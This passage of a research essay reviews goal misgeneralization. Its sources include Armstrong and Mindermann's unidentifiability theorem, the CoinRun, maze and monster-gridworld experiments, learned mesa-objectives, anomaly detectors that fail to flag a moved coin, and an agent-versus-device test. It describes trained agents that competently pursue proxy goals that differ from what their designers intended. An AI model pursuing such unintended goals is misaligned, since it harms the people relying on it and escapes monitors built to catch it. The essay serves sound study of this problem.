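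Other measures of simplicity do not solve this problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the planner that ignores its reward, because that planner takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring only a simple reward or only a simple planner does not help, since each degenerate pair has a simple reward, a simple planner, or both. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses one pair in some situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

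### The same freedom in the arithmetic of regret

One might still hope to measure how much of an agent's regret comes from its goal and how much from its competence. The split below, which is not from Armstrong and Mindermann, only adds and subtracts the same quantity.

Write $J^R(\pi)$ for the average return of $\pi$ on the target under the intended reward $R$. Let $\pi^*_R$ be an optimal policy for $R$, and let $\pi^*_g$ be an optimal policy for some candidate goal $g$. Then the regret of $\pi$ under $R$ is

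$$J^R(\pi^*_R)-J^R(\pi)=\underbrace{J^R(\pi^*_R)-J^R(\pi^*_g)}_{\text{goal part}}+\underbrace{J^R(\pi^*_g)-J^R(\pi)}_{\text{capability part}} .$$

The goal part is the intended return lost by pursuing $g$ perfectly instead of $R$. The capability part is the difference in intended return between perfect pursuit of $g$ and the agent's actual behaviour.

Policies A and B both collect the coin in 40 of the 100 shifted levels. If the coin is worth 1, each has an intended return of 0.4 and a regret of 0.6. Suppose also that A always takes the fastest route to the end and that every coin is avoidable. The table splits the regret for each of four candidate goals $g$. Its last two columns give each policy's return on $g$ as a share of the best possible return.

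| Candidate goal $g$ | Goal part | Capability part | A's score on $g$ | B's score on $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin ($g=R$) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reach the end as fast as possible | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reach the end without touching the coin | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Do exactly what this policy does ($g=R_\pi$) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For both policies, the whole regret of 0.6 is due to lost capability if $g$ is the intended objective, and to a wrong goal if $g$ is the tailored reward $R_\pi$. The identity holds in every row, so it gives no reason to prefer one choice of $g$ over another.

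The capability part can also be negative. A policy that perfectly pursued "reach the end without touching the coin" would earn no intended return. Policy A earns 0.4 because it keeps failing to avoid the coin. Incompetence at a harmful goal can benefit the designers, so we can't treat the two parts as percentages of the blame.

The split between goal and capability is also ambiguous when several policies are optimal for the same goal. Suppose the goal is just to reach the end, at any speed. An agent that picks up every coin on the way and one that dodges every coin are then both optimal. Comparing A with the first gives a goal part of 0 and a capability part of 0.6, while comparing it with the second gives 1 and −0.4. Getting a single answer requires a rule for choosing among the optimal policies, such as taking the one with the highest intended return. This rule would attribute A's missed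 coins to its capability, even though A has no reason to collect them. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, since every policy is optimal for it.

For a fixed $g$ and a fixed rule for ties, the two parts depend on the agent only through its intended return. They are therefore the same for A and B, so the split, like the expected loss, cannot distinguish the two agents. In the second row, it attributes all of B's regret to the goal of reaching the end quickly, although B never reaches the end.

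The scores on $g$ distinguish the policies. If we allow only the first two goals and assign each policy the one on which it scores higher, then A is trying to reach the end and B is trying to get the coin, so all of A's regret comes from a wrong goal and all of B's from lost capability. This natural diagnosis depends on excluding the goal in the last row, on which both policies score perfectly.

### What more varied environments can settle

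Watching the agent in more environments can narrow down the candidate goals. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the limits of this approach. They distinguish two kinds of *unidentifiability*, which means that two or more goals fit the available evidence equally well.

*Representational unidentifiability* is ambiguity that comes from how rewards are represented as numbers. If we double every reward, or add 5 to each, the agent still prefers the same policies. A constant reward also creates ambiguity, because it makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. No experiment can remove this ambiguity. Amin and Singh consider differences of scale superficial, since rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every environment are for practical purposes the same reward. They exclude constant rewards by definition.

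*Experimental unidentifiability* arises because the agent has not yet faced a choice that would distinguish between its possible goals. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. It would do this if only $x$ were rewarding, but it might also do so if another square, $y$, had a smaller reward. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one new maze, the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4, which shows that $y$ is rewarding and gives some idea of how large each reward is.

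An experimenter who can freely rearrange the environment needs few trials to learn how an agent values different states. Amin and Singh pair up the states and let the agent stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. Its choice reveals which state it values more, and repeated knockout rounds identify the best and worst states. For each remaining state, they then offer the agent a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until it is almost indifferent. For $d$ states and an accuracy of $\epsilon$, the number of environments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

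They also simulated an agent on a ten-by-ten grid, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5 on average.

Moving the coin in the coin game removes an experimental ambiguity of this kind. Langosco and colleagues point out that another remains, because the agent might be heading for a tall, left-facing wall instead of simply moving right. Their further experiments favoured the second explanation. Varied environments are very useful for resolving such ambiguities, and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks for this purpose, aiming to learn a reward that still applies to new tasks. According to the paper, most earlier work had aimed only to mimic behaviour in the environments already observed.

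But Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment, and policy B does not. If B jams against an obstacle and we assume it is acting optimally, we have to conclude that its goal is to be there. If we moved the obstacle and B jammed against it again, that would seem to confirm the conclusion.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of unidentifiability, which comes from not knowing how rational the agent is. Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily remove it. All the test levels can be treated as one large environment, in which the agent's situation includes which level it is in. The agent then has a single policy for the whole collection, and their theorem applies to that policy as before. Requiring rewards to depend only on where the agent is, and not on what it does there, makes the tailored reward $R_\pi$ harder to construct, but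 it does not rule out the planner that ignores its reward or the negated pair.

### Evidence from outside the policy

A reader of *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik's note on capability and alignment as separate axes, took Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem to mean that a policy does not divide into a planner and a reward, and so questioned the need for two axes. The reply was that the theorem shows only that the naive way of dividing a policy fails without extra assumptions, and that researchers can get further evidence by *fine-tuning* a model (training it a little further) or *prompting* it differently (changing its instructions).

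This reply is right about what the theorem proves. Fine-tuning changes the agent, so what it does afterwards is not part of the original policy. If B starts clearing obstacles after a few extra examples, we learn something we could not have learned from a full record of its earlier behaviour.

But the result could mean that the model already had the skill and the examples brought it out, or that the examples taught it something new. Even a simple test requires an assumption. If B goes straight to the coin once the obstacles are gone, we can infer that the coin was already its goal and that the obstacles had blocked it, but only by assuming that removing them did not change the goal.

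Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's goals and often agree. They infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that nobody learned these from observation alone. They call them *normative assumptions*. Their role is easiest to see in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward $R$ explains a policy, one needs

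$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

which has no value until someone says how probable each planner is.

A common choice is *noisy rationality*, which assumes that the agent usually picks good actions, and that the worse an action is, the less often the agent picks it. This works when mistakes are random, but if an agent makes the same mistake every time, the method treats the repetition as evidence of a preference. Applying it to policy B would lead to much the same error as assuming perfect play.

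Armstrong and Mindermann think there is still hope. They see a large space between assuming full or noisy rationality, which is too strong, and assuming only simplicity, which is too weak. They mention one method, then still under review, that starts from noisy rationality and adjusts its model of the planner to fit an agent that makes systematic mistakes.

### Goals as patterns of behaviour or as parts of a mechanism

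Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour, so their definition does not require a model to represent its goal internally. They were inspired by the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the model does the corresponding task well there without further tuning. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, and which goals these are depends on the setting, so Shah and colleagues say that a model has no unique "revealed objective".

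Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires the behaviour to be consistent with some goal other than the intended one. If any goal may count, this condition excludes nothing, because every policy is consistent with the goal of doing exactly what it does. The agent that got stuck near the top of the map when its view was upside down would be consistent with the goal of staying near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues guard against this by choosing examples where the model scores close to the best possible on a "non-trivial" task, but they do not define "non-trivial". They also require that the model could do the intended task after quick tuning, which they call a provisional test of capability. The behavioural view therefore has to assume which goals are worth considering and that quick tuning reveals abilities the model already had.

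Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, look for the goal inside the system. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches for ways to achieve an objective represented within it. Whether it does so depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that.

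"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes two objectives. The *behavioral objective* is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from what the system does. Arguably everything has one, even a brick. For a system that does no searching, it may just be a reward of 1 for doing whatever the system does, which is the tailored reward $R_\pi$ again. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion that a trained optimizer actually uses in its search. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may be searching for doors or for red things, and the difference will show if it meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. On this view, there is a fact about which goal the agent has even before anyone builds a maze that reveals it.

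Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how looking inside an agent could help identify its goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat it, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure she follows, we might see that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, which would mean she wants money. If she instead estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants to flatter him.

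The example works because the parts of the procedure have helpful names. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that we have to be sure a variable labelled as Alice's chance of winning really stands for it. A neural network has no such labels. In an online exchange with Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes guessed that Armstrong thinks even a perfect model of someone's brain would not reveal their preferences without a function that extracts them from it.

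The internal view must also assume that the system searches. If the coin agent is just a large set of habits, it has no mesa-objective, though it can still run skilfully past every coin. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that search gives a system a coherent objective. They consider this reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

The two objectives can also differ. According to *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, an essay on these definitions, Hubinger thinks the most important catastrophic failures are intentional ones, so he assumes that giving a system the right internal objective will also make it behave well. Someone who expects serious harm from systems without a clear internal objective has less reason to define the problem this way.

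Ngo and colleagues take a position in between. Their "internally-represented goals" include both explicit models of reward and implicitly learned representations that play a similar part in the system's decisions. This definition covers agents that do not search through plans, but it requires saying what counts as a similar part. For example, an engineer might find a signal in the coin agent's network that grows stronger as the agent moves right. To call this signal the agent's goal, the engineer would have to show that the agent acts in order to strengthen it, and that the signal does not just track the agent's position.

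## Reinforcement-learning experiments that tell the failures apart

Games suit this problem because an agent has to do many things in them besides score. When an agent misses a coin, an experimenter can still see which pits it jumped and where it stopped, whereas a misclassified image gives only a wrong label. Langosco and colleagues think the two failures are hard to disentangle in classification and easier to separate in reinforcement learning, where capability roughly means understanding how the environment works and the goal roughly corresponds to the reward. An experimenter can guess a proxy objective, which supplies the kind of assumption that a policy alone cannot. They can then build levels where the proxy and the intended objective lead to different places, and measure something besides reward.

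"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022) presents its experiments as the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in neural networks trained by reward. Most of the experiments adapt games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few. The agents typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

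### CoinRun with an invisible coin

When the coin moved to a random place, the agent collected it less often. Its reward would have fallen in the same way if it had started falling into pits. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted two outcomes separately. They recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when it reached the end but missed the coin. They counted capability failures on the training levels and goal misgeneralization on the altered ones, so the two counts do not fully describe what happened on the altered levels. But each case of goal misgeneralization is evidence of skill, because the agent had to get past every obstacle to reach the end.

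The number of coins collected also needs a baseline, since an agent heading for the wall hits some coins by accident. To get one, the researchers measured how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Policies A and B each collected 40 coins in 100 levels. A ignores the coin, so it would still run through about 40 invisible ones, while B steers by the coin and would presumably find far fewer. This test requires no guess about what else the agent might be pursuing. It does not measure competence, though, because an agent stuck at the first obstacle would also score the same whether or not it could see the coin.

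Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so the agents may not have been completely indifferent to it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it collected coins only when it happened to run into them.

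Changing the training levels removed most of the problem. When just 2% of them had randomly placed coins, Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin much more reliably, and raising that share helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level also found coins in the rest of the level. So these networks can learn to seek coins, and the original failure came from training levels that didn't require it. This doesn't show that the original agent had the skill to go for the coin, because training on different levels produces a different agent.

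### The permeable wall

An agent that goes to the end of the level could have learned to move right or to head for the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues tested both explanations and found that two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies.

Their training method uses an *actor* and a *critic*. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate. The actor and critic share most of their network. To find out what affected the critic's estimates, the researchers gave it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also mapped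 which parts of the picture most influenced the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they warn that such maps are often hard to interpret.

They then let the agent pass through the end wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor pursuing what the critic valued would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. The actor kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The reward could not have revealed this mismatch between actor and critic, because an agent that has missed the coin earns nothing whether it stops at the wall or goes through.

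This result complicates attempts to find an agent's goal by looking inside its network. The critic's estimate is the most obvious place to look, but relying on it would have led to the wrong prediction about what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues add that, because of such mismatches between critic and behavior, an agent could pursue a wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

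The wall test partly answers the objection that other goals could explain the same runs, because it is strong evidence against one rival. If the agent stopped at the wall on even 3% of its visits, the chance of it passing through 114 times in a row would be only about 3%. But the goal "get as far from the start as possible" would produce the same runs as "move right", and so would a fixed habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles. The habit is a natural explanation because this agent has no memory and chooses each action from a single picture, though a memoryless agent can still pursue a goal. Further levels could separate some of these explanations. For example, an agent that starts at the right-hand end would have to go left to get far from its starting point. But no such level could rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores its reward.

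Langosco and colleagues concede that other objectives may explain the behaviour in their experiments, and say that for their purposes they need only show that a plausible proxy exists. That standard is reasonable for showing that an agent can fail competently, but it is not enough to predict what the agent will do after the next change. For example, "move right" and "get far from the start" lead to different behaviour once the starting point moves.

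### Corners, gems and keys

In the first of two maze experiments, a mouse was trained to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. From the reward alone, they could have learned only that the mouse rarely got the cheese, which would also be true of a mouse that could no longer solve mazes. They could tell that this mouse had the wrong goal because it kept reaching the same corner in new mazes, which it had to solve to get there.

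The researchers also trained mice with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the mice did when the cheese could be anywhere. The researchers were mildly surprised that the mice kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though going there no longer always earned the reward. So a little variety in training does not always help as much as it did in CoinRun.

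In the second maze experiment, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not learn to head for a fixed location. It was then tested in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it usually went to the gem. Excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. An agent that chose either object with equal probability would almost never produce such a lopsided result.

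The agent clearly preferred yellow things to lines, but whether that preference is an error depends on what the designers wanted. Reward is an especially poor guide here because the agent almost always failed if they wanted lines and almost always succeeded if they wanted yellow things. Langosco and colleagues say only that this is goal misgeneralization if the agent is meant to collect lines.

In *keys and chests*, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the already collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen.

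The agent's average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but the two averages are not quite comparable because the best possible score may differ. The number of chests an agent can open is limited by the number of keys in the training mazes and by the number of chests in the test mazes. A detour for useless keys may also delay the reward without reducing the total, if the agent eventually opens every chest. The order in which the agent collected things was therefore more informative than its score.

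In later work, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how well their agents did on the proxy and added a test on levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to the same behaviour. An agent that had lost its skills would do badly on those levels too, while one with a wrong goal would not.

### One agent, two shifts

Unlike these experiments, the sphere game of Shah and colleagues produces both failures in the same trained agent, which makes it the cleanest comparison. They took the agent from other researchers' work on learning by imitation rather than building it to display the problem. In training, its expert partner disappeared at a random point, so the agent had to remember the order in which to visit the spheres. The agent earned no reward for following the partner, but a separate part of its training taught it to predict where the partner was, which may have made following easier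 to learn.

The same network got stuck when its view was upside down but skilfully followed the "anti-expert", the researchers' name for a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order. A difference in training therefore cannot explain why it got stuck in one test and navigated well in the other.

The researchers ran 100 games with each kind of partner. The heavy penalties that the agent collected with the anti-expert suggest that it was skilled, and its paths show that it used that skill to follow its partner. The flipped test is less informative about goals, because an agent that can't find its way might still be trying to follow its partner or to earn reward, and its behaviour wouldn't show which.

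In Shah and colleagues' *monster gridworld*, the shift is subtler, and the agent itself causes it. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earns 1 point and a monster's attack costs 1, but if the agent has a shield, the attack destroys the monster and the shield instead. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. The researchers trained some agents on games of 25 steps, in which monsters are nearly always present, and tested them on games of 200 steps.

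Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after the first 25 steps. Shields are then worthless, but agents trained on short games kept collecting them and picked up fewer apples than agents trained on long games of 200 steps. The low apple count by itself could mean that they had become bad at finding things. The shield count rules this out, because they would then have collected fewer shields too. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on long games collected shields at about the rate of a random agent, as expected if they no longer sought shields and only ran into them by chance.

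The possible goals range from always preferring shields to preferring them only when there are monsters, and the agents trained on short games fell somewhere in between. They had earned points in training for eating apples but never for picking up shields, so the reward contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. But agents could score well enough in short games with either goal that training did not correct the difference. Agents trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on games of 200.

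In a third game, the agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns while it plays, and the game never restarts. As it got better at chopping, it felled nearly everything, and its reward dropped almost to zero for a long time. From the reward alone, the agent seemed to have forgotten how to chop. To check, the researchers took the policy at various points in training and let it play separate games in which felled trees grew back at once. They calculated its "affinity" for trees as

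$$a=\frac{\rho_\pi-\rho_{\text{random}}}{\rho_{\text{greedy}}-\rho_{\text{random}}},$$

where $\rho_\pi$ is the policy's total reward in such a game, and the other two terms are the average rewards of a random policy and of one that chops as fast as it can. An affinity of 0 means no more interest in trees than chance would produce, and 1 means maximal greed. Around the time of the collapse, the agent still had a clearly positive affinity when only one to three trees were left. It could chop perfectly well, and had run out of trees because it did. Later it learned to leave the last few standing, and the forest and the reward recovered.

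Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model trained without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was and then answered correctly. They found this unnecessary question by measuring how likely the model was to reply with a question or an answer at each turn. They would have missed it if they had only scored whether the answers were correct.

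### Detectors that miss the moved coin

Experimenters can compare an agent's behaviour with goals they have thought of beforehand, but an agent in use would need its own way to notice that its goal no longer fits its situation. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to give the coin agent this ability. They trained it with the coin at the end of the level, and trained a second agent, the "expert", with coins in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 altered levels, and the expert chose its next action whenever a detector flagged that it was in difficulty. More frequent help is likely to improve the result, so the researchers compared detectors at equal rates of asking for help.

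Five of the detectors measured uncertainty in the agent's choice of action. One, for example, asked for help when even the most probable action had a low probability. All five increased the reward, but the timing of the requests suggests that they didn't catch the failure. The agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin, and hardly ever when it met the coin on the way. This makes sense if the agent was competently heading for the wall, because it had no reason to hesitate before it got there.

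The researchers also tried Deep-SVDD, a method that learns what normal observations look like and scores how unusual a new one is. They applied it to the raw picture or to the agent's internal representation of it. Both versions did better than the five detectors based on uncertainty, though the raw-picture version was only barely better.

The researchers then had the agent ask for help at random moments. This clearly beat all five uncertainty detectors and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. Even the best detector only roughly tied with random asking, which is a poor result, but it doesn't show that all sophisticated detectors lose to a simple heuristic, as people sometimes summarise this line of work. The researchers suspect that random asking works because it brings in the expert early, before the agent has gone wrong.

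To measure how much better a detector could be, the researchers trained two systems directly on the altered levels to decide when the expert should take over. A real monitor could not be trained this way, but both systems far outperformed every other method, which showed plenty of room for improvement. The first received the raw picture and learned to call the expert when a coin appeared. It called the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin in view and never without one. The second received only the agent's internal representation. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4% of the time without one, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins in its own training levels lay.

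The second system would have earned more by using the coin's position if it could, so Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect. Their anomaly detector used the representation from the network's second-to-last layer, and earlier layers might still represent the coin. But the suggestion agrees with Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin did not affect the critic.

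If the agent in the standard example of goal misgeneralization has no representation of coins, it may lack a skill it needs to fetch them. Shah and colleagues' stricter definition might then count the example as a failure of capability. That depends on how quickly further training could teach the agent to notice coins, which none of these experiments measured.

### Proxies chosen in advance

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers thought of a proxy first and then built levels to expose it. The results are therefore a poor guide to how common goal misgeneralization is, and the candidate goals are limited to those the researchers thought of. The observed behaviour is still real. The mouse did go to the corner, and the same method could have shown that a prediction was wrong, as it did for the wall.

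Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, relied less on guesses. They trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents learned one target and others learned two in sequence. They then placed two objects at a time in new mazes, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and ran 100 games for each agent and pair. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. The first two figures reveal a preference without anyone having to specify it beforehand, and the last identifies agents that can no longer reach either object.

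An agent without a stable goal might prefer one object to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. To test for this, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing. Nothing in training had required this consistency. The percentage measures only how well the scores predicted the direction of the preference, not how often the agents reached either object.

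These agents generally favoured shape over colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent went to the yellow gem rather than the red line. The gem experiment tested only one pair of objects, with different mazes and a different network, so it does not establish a general rule about what such agents learn. Brown and Young also found that agents trained on two targets in succession kept some preference for the first target's features. The agent's goal therefore depended on its whole training history, and someone who chose a proxy by looking only at the last stage could have missed that goal.

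The experimenters still chose the agents' options. An agent that went to the nearest object, or to one corner of the maze, would look inconsistent in this test even if it followed its rule perfectly. And a consistent ranking of objects may only reflect how strongly each one attracts the network, which need not involve a goal.

Reading the policy itself would avoid the need for a list of candidates. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) tries this with SYMPOL, a method for training policies as readable decision trees. It tests an agent that crosses a small grid with lava on it. The target is always in the top right corner during training and moves to random places afterwards. It argues that an engineer can spot the misbehaviour by looking at the tree, for instance by checking whether it ever uses the target's position, while other methods would need extra tools or elaborate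 tests. This works for a small grid and a policy small enough to read, but the CoinRun agent is a large network that works from pixels, and nobody can read it this way.

### When a wrong goal looks like lost skill

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak at the time. All the examples she found came from demonstrations, and some of these relied on crude differences between training and test. Her example of a CoinRun agent that looks for cheese mixes up two of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, but the criticism applies to both. She found no case of harm in the real world. She stressed that researchers had observed only behaviour, and so could not know which goal a system had learned, if any. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on Shah and colleagues' paper, agreed in an interview quoted in the review, calling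 "goal misgeneralization" a shorthand because the system may just be following the wrong heuristic.

Hadshar's most serious objection is that, outside games, a wrong goal often comes with a failure of capability. Her example is a system that classified photographs of skin lesions and was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues list this as goal misgeneralization, with "detect rulers" as the wrong goal. But however well the system detects rulers, it is bad at diagnosing cancer, and a hospital would describe the same mistakes as a lack of skill.

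The two descriptions are compatible, and an engineer could test the first by measuring how closely the system's answers track the presence of a ruler. If they track it almost perfectly, the system has kept a skill and applied it to the wrong thing. But this would not show whether the system could recognise cancer if it were trained to, because detecting rulers doesn't help with diagnosis. The coin agent is easier to judge because jumping over pits helps it reach the coin as much as the wall, so we can watch it use the necessary skills while it goes to the wrong place.

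Hadshar infers that if systems with very wrong goals usually have failing capabilities too, developers are unlikely to release them. This is plausible when the failure shows up in testing. However, the coin agent did its job reliably on every kind of level it had trained on. The agent in the monster gridworld did well as long as there were monsters, so a developer who tested it for 25 steps would have had no reason to hold it back.

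## Tests that score goal pursuit and capability separately

In most of these experiments, people judged from the paths that a mouse was heading for a corner or an agent for a wall. Langosco and colleagues also wanted a criterion that a computer could apply to a record of play. They adapted one from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), a paper on how an observer should decide whether to describe a system by its goal or by its reactions.

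### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues call a system described by its reactions a *device* and one described by its goal an *agent*. A thermostat can be described as starting to heat when the temperature falls below the setting, or as keeping the temperature close to the setting, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. For a network that plays Go by reacting to each position, the description of its reactions is a huge list of numbers, while the goal description, "it wants to win at Go", is short.

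Their test starts with a list of possible goals. For each goal, the observer works out the best moves in every situation and assumes that a goal-seeker makes one of them with probability $1-\epsilon$ and slips with probability $\epsilon$. The observer also lists possible devices, which are fixed rules for responding to what the system sees. Each goal and each device gives the observed trajectory $\tau$ some probability. Averaging these probabilities, with a prior weight $\eta$ for each candidate, produces two mixtures. In the notation of Langosco and colleagues,

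$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

If the observer considers agents and devices equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)} .$$

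Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. They averaged over $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1. Suppose the object makes 20 moves, each of which is the only best move towards the red balloon. Given that goal, the probability of these moves is $\int_0^1(1-\epsilon)^{20}\,d\epsilon=1/21$. With four equally likely goals, the agent mixture gives them a probability of at least $1/84$. An object moving at random would make the same 20 moves with probability about one in a trillion.

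The devices in this grid react only to the cell in front of them and their own last move. The test classified running in circles and following the walls as device behaviour, although both are orderly, because a few such rules predict them well. It classified an object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away as an agent, with odds of about 100,000 to 1. A system can therefore be an agent on this test without being very good at reaching its goal.

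Langosco and colleagues use this comparison in their formal definition. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the trajectories it produces there.

The researchers tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they generated themselves instead of training agents. In the normal run, the path is the shortest one from a random start to the usual goal cell. In the wrong-goal run, the path still leads to that cell after the goal has moved. The robust run takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is. The capability failure imitates an agent that has memorised a single route. It moves at random for 50 steps unless it comes across the route, which it then follows. The list of possible goals included every accessible cell, so the researchers did not have to specify which proxy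 to look for.

| Run | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number means a better explanation. For the wrong-goal run, the difference is 15.9, so the agent mixture makes the run about $e^{15.9}$, or eight million, times more probable than the device mixture does. For the capability failure, the device mixture's number is lower by 3, which gives odds of about 20 to 1 for a device and a probability of 0.047 for an agent. The published probability of 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6, which is consistent with 72 and 69 being rounded.

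The test therefore separates the two failures, which the loss could not do. But the evidence for the capability failure is much weaker than the evidence for the wrong goal. Guessing each of 50 moves among four directions gives a negative log-likelihood of $50\log 4\approx 69.3$, so the device mixture did no better than guessing. The test classified the system as a device because the agent mixture did slightly worse. An observer who began more than about 93% confident that the system was an agent would still consider an agent more likely than a device after the test.

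Policy B, which heads for the coin but often jams at an obstacle, shows a gap in the formal definition. If the goal of reaching the coin predicts its moves better than any fixed rule does, B counts as an agent, and its reward is low, so it meets both conditions for goal misgeneralization. That is the wrong diagnosis. Langosco and colleagues' informal definition avoids it by requiring that the agent appear to optimize a *different* reward. To apply this requirement, one can compute how probable each goal is given the trajectory,

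$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),$$

and check whether the intended objective comes out on top.

Policy A raises the opposite problem. If the observer's list of devices includes "keep moving right and jump over whatever is in front", A may be classified as a device, in which case its failure no longer counts as goal misgeneralization. The same might happen to the CoinRun agent. The result depends on which rules the observer includes and how much weight it gives each one.

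The result also depends on how the test assumes agents pursue goals. In one of Orseau and colleagues' runs, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A model of agents that keep one goal scored 92.1 on the negative-log scale, worse than the 64.5 for devices. When the researchers allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent score improved to 30.3 and the test classified the object as an agent.

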